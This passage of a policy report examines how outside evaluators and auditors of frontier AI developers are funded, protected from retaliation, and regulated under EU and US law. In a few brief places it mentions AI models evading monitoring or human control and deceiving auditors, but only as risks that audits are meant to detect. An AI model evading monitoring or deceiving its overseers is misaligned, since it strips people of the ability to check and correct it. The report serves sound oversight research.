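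The hospital's insurer would care about wrong medical advice but not about whether a model inside the developer's company could evade monitoring. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the uncertain risks of developing it. Payout limits also weaken an insurer's interest in catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

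Two of the paper's 48 authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from demand for AI insurance. One is Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member who appears in Bak-Coleman's map of connections.

Investors can demand an audit before investing, but a developer with many willing investors can choose one that doesn't. Large customers may have more influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit by accredited auditors before buying AI for sensitive work such as health and defence. That would not reach developers with little interest in government contracts. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritise selling products.

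### Liability for false assurance

People who relied on a careless safety report could try to sue the evaluator, much as investors sue accountants. They would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty, fell below a professional standard and caused their loss. All three are hard to prove in AI evaluation, which has no settled standard and where evaluators warn readers not to rely on them too heavily. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

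Stricter liability could deter evaluators from auditing the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A 0.1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages has an expected cost of $1 million, so a sensible auditor would decline the work at that price. The developer could also sue the auditor if an honest report hurt its sales or share price.

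The paper therefore proposes safe harbours only for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Developers and auditors could not both escape liability for the same harm. The paper also warns against giving developers broad legal immunity in return for shallow audits. A reasonable approach would hold evaluators fully liable for dishonesty, such as reporting tests they never ran, and cap damages for honest mistakes.

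### Retaliation

A developer that dislikes a report can end the evaluator's access, leave it out of the next evaluation or threaten to sue. An evaluator may hold back even if the developer does none of these. METR acknowledged in its May report that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it challenged. Brundage and colleagues add that news coverage of safety incidents can bring a backlash against the developer, which gives evaluators another reason to soften their conclusions.

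METR has raised enough money this year that it could probably buy tokens for public models if developers stopped providing them free, but it could not buy access to unreleased models. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Employees who help an evaluator also risk being fired. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that OpenAI gave no further details.

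The three researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged staff from speaking freely. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

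The public evidence does not settle whether this was retaliation. But colleagues can become more cautious with evaluators without knowing what happened, and an embedded evaluator depends on what they are willing to tell it.

Evaluators and their supporters have proposed several protections, including fixed terms of access, which reduce what an evaluator loses by writing a harsh report. Suppose an evaluator hopes to test a developer's next four models, and a harsh report would cut its chance of each invitation from 90% to 50%. It would lose 1.6 expected evaluations (4 × 0.4). If a contract guaranteed access to the next three models, it would lose only 0.4. The pressure to soften reports would return as the contract neared its end. A single long, non-renewable term would avoid that, but the developer would then have to replace a good evaluator in a field that has very few.

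Guaranteed funding would protect evaluators that charge fees. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose could keep paying an evaluator after a developer shut it out, and the evaluator could work on public models in the meantime. But the evaluator would still lose the information that made its reports most valuable.

A clause against retaliation would be hard to enforce because the evaluator would have to prove why the developer ended its access. The contract could shift that burden to the developer. If access ended within a year of a critical report, the developer would have to show a referee that it had a good reason and had recorded it before seeing the draft. The evaluator should also be free to announce that its access has ended. The contract would also need to set response times and a minimum capacity to prevent slower forms of retaliation, such as late answers and tight usage limits.

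Whistleblower protection matters most for the developer's own staff. Even without a law, a developer could give employees a written list of what they may tell an evaluator and promise not to punish them for disclosing anything on it. Such a list might have prevented the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, or at least made it easier to judge. Developers could also promise not to sue evaluators that follow agreed rules for handling secrets.

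### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combines many of these tools into one system. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that the institute is trying to make outside auditing of leading AI developers effective and universal. Other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the paper also reflects evaluators' interests.

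Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to private information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while a riskier version runs inside the company, or test a model shortly before the developer gives it a new tool. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

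The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed the same month cover only what an evaluator can see and use.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, reviews some private documents and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
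| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, repeats some internal tests, and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years and can examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
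| AAL-4, very high | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment soon. AAL-4 would be strong enough for rivals such as the United States and China to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

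METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had some features of AAL-1. METR's longer assessment at Anthropic in the autumn came closer to AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and relies mainly on direct evidence, while METR had to use Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models. Both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and more access would not necessarily have resolved that uncertainty.

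The rules on independence get stricter from AAL-1 to AAL-3. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also observe a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor, limit their reliance on any one client and disclose the terms of the work. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company pays for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report.

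Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company at any level. Because experts are scarce, the paper would let a recent employee of a developer work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no such tie. Lead auditors might also be required to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Auditors would register their test plans, choose their own methods and keep records that another auditor could use to repeat the work. Each report would state its assurance level and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. If the developer made a major change to the model, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level pending review.

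Payment is the weakest part of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend on the companies they audit, but they did not choose one. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic, in which both companies invest, moves away from that independence.

### The case against voluntary evaluation

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think that voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that a test for dangerous abilities matters only if somebody has to act on a bad result, and they know of no outside evaluation that forced a developer to delay or withhold a model. They also object that evaluators take on a burden of proof that should fall on developers, who under voluntary evaluation continue their work until an outsider demonstrates a danger. Because leading researchers have warned that AI could cause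 human extinction, these campaigners think developers should have to show that their work is safe before continuing.

These critics think developers get free testing and good publicity from organisations that depend on them for access. Evaluators also attract money and talented people that could have gone to campaigns for binding laws. Even an accurate report can do damage if a politician reads that today's model cannot cause a particular catastrophe and decides that regulation can wait.

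Defenders reply that a law requiring evaluations needs people who can carry them out. Legislators can more easily make an existing practice compulsory than create an agency and hope it invents the methods later. Some jurisdictions have passed AI laws, and defenders credit evaluators with helping to bring that about. They also compare AI with medicines, which the US came to regulate in stages. Congress waited until 1962 to require manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked.

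The history of drug regulation supports both sides. The 1962 law was easier to carry out because it built on an existing agency, but much of the political will to pass it came after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

The critics are right that evaluators lack power, since none of the seven tools lets an evaluator stop a release. Their claim about money is harder to assess, because METR's donors might otherwise have paid for campaigns, but they might equally have funded other research or given nothing to AI safety.

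The defenders' argument is a good reason to develop skilled evaluators, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever terms a developer offers. Legislators who make an existing practice compulsory may copy its faults, including a developer's right to veto a report or choose its own evaluator.

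## Enforcement by law in the European Union and the United States

The EU and several American states have started to include outside evaluation in their laws. Most of the rules apply to developers rather than evaluators, and some of those already enacted will not take effect until 2028 or 2029.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the power to evaluate models and fine their developers began in August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
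| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for developers that sign | European Commission, through the AI Act | None of its own |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
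| California's SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Loss of official status |
| California's AB 1405 | Enacted; register due by January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed in Congress | Department of Commerce would license evaluators | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | CAISI would license evaluators | Not law |
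| White House accord | Pledge | Nobody | None |

### The Commission's own evaluations

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate such a model to investigate those risks, or evaluate any general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine developers that refuse access. Unlike METR, these experts therefore do not depend on a developer's goodwill.

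A separate regulation sets out the procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information.

The European Commission published a draft implementing regulation in March, and the final wording may differ. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, praised the draft's provisions on access. Under the draft, the Commission could demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

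The draft was weaker on independence. The Commission would consider an expert's ties to the developer over the previous 12 months, including shared ownership, management, staff and contracts, but no particular tie would disqualify an expert. The draft did not require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The 12-month period would still have covered Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR, which AEF-1's checklist missed.

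Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two other EU agencies. The medicines agency bars experts who have worked for drug companies in the past three years, and the food safety agency makes experts declare their interests from the past five years. Because AI has far fewer experts, Uuk proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028 and then applying stricter limits. But Uuk wanted to ban experts immediately from taking jobs with developers for 12 months after an evaluation. This is a sensible compromise, because the prospect of a job can be a more serious conflict of interest than a past job.

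The draft did not require the Commission to publish its results or set a minimum time for testing. An expert could therefore examine a model's weights, and the public could still learn less than it does from one of METR's shorter tests. Uuk recommended publishing summaries with trade secrets removed.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed for the same risk. It can also proceed without outsiders if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must account for the resulting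 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. A developer that offered poor terms might receive no suitable applications and then cite the shortage. The Commission's AI Office could guard against this by checking the developer's terms as well as how long it searched.

After release, developers that sign the Code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms come closer to a right to publish than anything in the American laws, but they cover only tests of models already on the market, and developers can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

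The Code leaves open how to judge whether an evaluator is qualified and independent. The AI Office presented a proposal to 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a plan to score evaluators on both qualities. Evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Workshop participants generally welcomed the plan but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office described the report as its current view, which may change.

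Scores can show differences that a pass or fail would hide, but the overall result will depend on how the AI Office combines them. If it averaged two scores out of ten, an evaluator with 9 for expertise and 2 for independence would get 5.5, the same as one with 6 and 5. A minimum score for independence would prevent the first evaluator's expertise from making up for its ties to the developer.

### The Illinois audit

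California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The Governor of California (2025) also highlighted the state's whistleblower protections and civil penalties.

Illinois used the same basic model and added a compulsory audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trained a dangerous model with less computing power could escape the requirement.

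The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on managing and disclosing risk, including by following its own published plan. The auditor doesn't have to test any model. A developer with a weak plan could pass by following it, though the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the audit:

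- Independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.
- Access. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require it to work on site and restrict note-taking.
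- Methods. The report must describe how the auditor worked and what kinds of information it reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.
- Publication. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditor as an organisation, while its staff are required only to disclose their conflicts. The ban also doesn't mention donors, so a charity with a large stake in the developer could fund the auditor without clearly breaking the rule.

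A developer must publish the report, but it decides what to redact, and the law doesn't appoint anyone to review those decisions. The developer must describe and justify the redactions only as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Illinois officials could therefore be in the same position as the British committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment.

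The law protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or senior colleagues, but it does not list the outside auditor as a recipient. An employee who told the auditor about a problem might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, although other employment laws could help. Adding auditors to the list would make staff more willing to talk to them.

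The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined at most $1 million for its first violation in Illinois, compared with $300 million under the AI Act. By Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate, a basic audit would cost more than half the maximum Illinois fine for a first failure to get one. Bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the fine.

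### Official lists of evaluators

California has restricted who may call themselves an evaluator. In September 2026, it enacted two laws that regulate evaluators but do not require any developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators that a public body has found competent to assess AI risks. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish application requirements and develop criteria by January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the developer's control. IVOs can charge developers a market price, but not one that depends on the result. Each year they must summarise their methods and report funding changes that affect their independence.

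An early version of the bill offered developers a much bigger incentive to use these organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Legislators removed this provision, and an audit is now only relevant evidence in a lawsuit. The change was reasonable, because strong legal protection would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

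The second law, AB 1405, covers audits that check whether AI systems have the controls state law requires. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule covers job talks like those between Anthropic and a member of METR's team, but METR's assessment probably would not count as an audit under AB 1405 because it did not check compliance with state law.

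An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months before or after an audit. The final law instead bans any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. This covers more kinds of ties but is harder to enforce than a fixed period.

Other states are experimenting on a smaller scale. Connecticut enacted a pilot programme with up to five approved organisations, and Virginia ordered a study of the idea. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

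### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

Two federal proposals would go further than California by making evaluations compulsory and licensing the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* summarises both. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced by members of both parties in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license the evaluators and would also provide for audits twice a year.

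The Great American draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would help small organisations afford the work, but it would also protect careless evaluators. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Illinois has prepared for a federal system by allowing developers to follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit requirements are equivalent or stricter.

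The White House accord is only a pledge, and no agency can fine a developer simply for breaking it. Leading developers promised, with the Trump administration's support, to use outside auditors or evaluators. Levi and colleagues report that the same administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that the accord could weaken independent verification by endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

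### False claims of independent testing

A developer could still break the law by lying about its evaluations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A false statement that independent experts had tested a model for safety could well meet that definition.

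The FTC brought a similar case against TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked each site every year, but the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these checks. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case in 2014.

Misleading impressions are harder to prove than false statements. If a developer advertised a model as "independently tested" without disclosing that it chose the evaluator and could veto the report, the FTC would have to show that customers reasonably understood the phrase to imply more independence than that. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Its authority over non-profits is limited, so it could act more easily against a developer over a system card than against the non-profit METR over a report.

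State laws apply more directly. California and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A developer that described a limited test as proof of safety could violate these prohibitions. But the laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would protect many optimistic interpretations of uncertain evidence.

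### A fuller plan for verification organisations

*Key Institutional Considerations*, published in November 2026, argues that these laws and bills focus too much on the largest developers and on catastrophes. Hospitals, schools and employers also need evidence about the AI systems they use. A model may need no outside evaluation when it helps write emails but could need one when a company uses it to screen job applicants. The paper recommends limiting each finding to a particular version, use and group of users.

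This would make evaluations more useful to the public, but it wouldn't replace tests of the developer. A school can find out whether an AI tutor gives good answers, but not whether the underlying model evaded monitoring inside the company that built it. Evaluators skilled at one task may also be unsuited to the other.

The paper therefore recommends approving evaluators for particular kinds of work. A designation body, which could be a government agency or a non-profit, would check their expertise, conflicts of interest and quality control, but would not do evaluations itself. No one who owned shares in a company, or had a close relative who did, could evaluate it. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess, which could rule out some consulting firms.

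After approval, the body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes cases and those that attracted credible complaints. It could accept the work, require corrections or find it seriously deficient. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported analysis at their own expense and could lose their status for repeated failures.

A separate authority would issue binding decisions on disputes over access. If evaluators still lacked important information, they could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass an evaluation by withholding information.

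The paper's plan for publication is less satisfactory. Different readers would receive different amounts of information:

- The developer and the designation body would get the full report. Regulators and courts would get it when a problem needed action.
- Companies that use the model would get the findings relevant to their own systems.
- Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results combined from many evaluations.
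- The public would get these combined results and a short statement about each evaluation, with its scope, overall result and limitations.

This would solve the problem DLA Piper found in Illinois, because somebody outside the company would always have the full report. But the public would see less than it does in many of METR's reports, and outside scientists would have little evidence to check. Evaluators should be able to publish more than the standard statement, with redactions only on agreed grounds.

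Much of this system doesn't exist yet. The paper acknowledges that there are no bodies to certify AI evaluators and no settled criteria for certification. A legislature that adopted the whole plan would also need to create or adapt several institutions, whereas California's law assigns most of the work to one existing agency.

### What the laws leave out

Compared with the five requirements for trustworthy evaluation, every regime has large gaps.

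| Requirement | European Union | Illinois audit (from 2028) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed interests | The March draft had the Commission consider experts' ties, but experts did not have to declare them | The report lists conflicts of the people involved | Approved evaluators report relevant changes in funding; registered auditors cannot seek a client's job during an audit |
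| Right to publish | The voluntary Code limits delays after a model's release | The developer must publish the report but can redact it | No right against the developer |
| Detailed methods | The March draft did not require the Commission to publish its evaluations | The report describes the auditor's methods | Approved evaluators summarise their methods each year |
| Independent replication | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
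| Several evaluators | The voluntary Code asks for an "adequate number" after release | One auditor is enough | No requirement |

No law yet requires independent replication or the use of several evaluators. None gives evaluators a general right to publish without the developer's consent, although the Code comes close for released models. Illinois will require some disclosure of interests and methods, but not a breakdown of an auditor's income by source or enough detail to repeat a test.

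Legislators could make replication possible by requiring developers to keep the evaluated version of a model available for a year and by letting a regulator order a second evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests setting aside part of a common fund for replication, with no veto for the companies that pay into it or for the original evaluator. The European Commission could also appoint two teams to test the same claim and publish how far their results agreed.

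### Who would control the licensing body

A body that licenses evaluators could come to favor AI developers, since many of the experts it needs have ties to them. California's law requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers could explain what is technically possible, but they could also argue for tests that their employers already pass.

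Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). Their support doesn't show that the law is weak, since companies may support a reasonable rule to avoid a worse one. A draft bill from Anthropic is more concerning. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could find serious failures in a company's monitoring without being able to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

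Even without a licensing body, developers influence evaluators by choosing who gets access. A licensing body would be an improvement if it published its reasons, kept developers' employees out of its decisions and let someone else assign the evaluators.

### Requirements before methods

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has none of its own. Malackowski and Malackowski object that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Auditors might respond by checking whether a company has the right documents, because this is easier to defend than a judgment about whether its safeguards would work.

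Detailed rules could also lock in a bad test. A law that required the easier version of the virology test in 2025 would have hidden o3's improvement over o1. Changing the law could take longer than developing the next model. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures cited in *Key Institutional Considerations*, so an annual audit could cover about six releases.

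This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of legislation, but not to postpone every requirement. An auditor can already check who funded an evaluation, whether the developer provided the promised access, and whether the report includes every planned test. The paper recommends adding requirements as methods improve, and having evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Illinois's 2028 start date leaves some time to prepare, but probably not enough to settle how to test whether a model would evade human control.

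### Political control

A government that licenses evaluators could exclude those it dislikes, just as one that funds them could cut their budgets. The risk is clearest in the United States because the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism. Under either federal proposal, part of the executive branch would decide who could do the mandatory evaluations.

California's law also leaves room for political judgment. It requires the state to have a procedure for suspending evaluators whose conduct reasonably calls their "integrity, objectivity, or competence" into question. Officials need that power to deal with dishonest evaluators, but they could also use it to suspend evaluators for being unpopular.

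The European Union concentrates power differently, in the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, chooses the experts for its own evaluations and, through the AI Office, is developing scores for the evaluators that developers hire. An evaluator that criticised the Commission might fear a lower score. Published scoring criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to penalise an evaluator for its conclusions.

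Letting more than one body approve evaluators would also help, because an organisation that lost its licence for political reasons could still work under a licence from another body. A federal law that overrode the states could remove this protection. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that evaluators avoid ideological conflicts of interest but notes that these are hard to identify. Officials who tried to screen for them could easily exclude people for their opinions. They would do better to judge evaluators on their funding, jobs and quality of past work, all of which outsiders can check.
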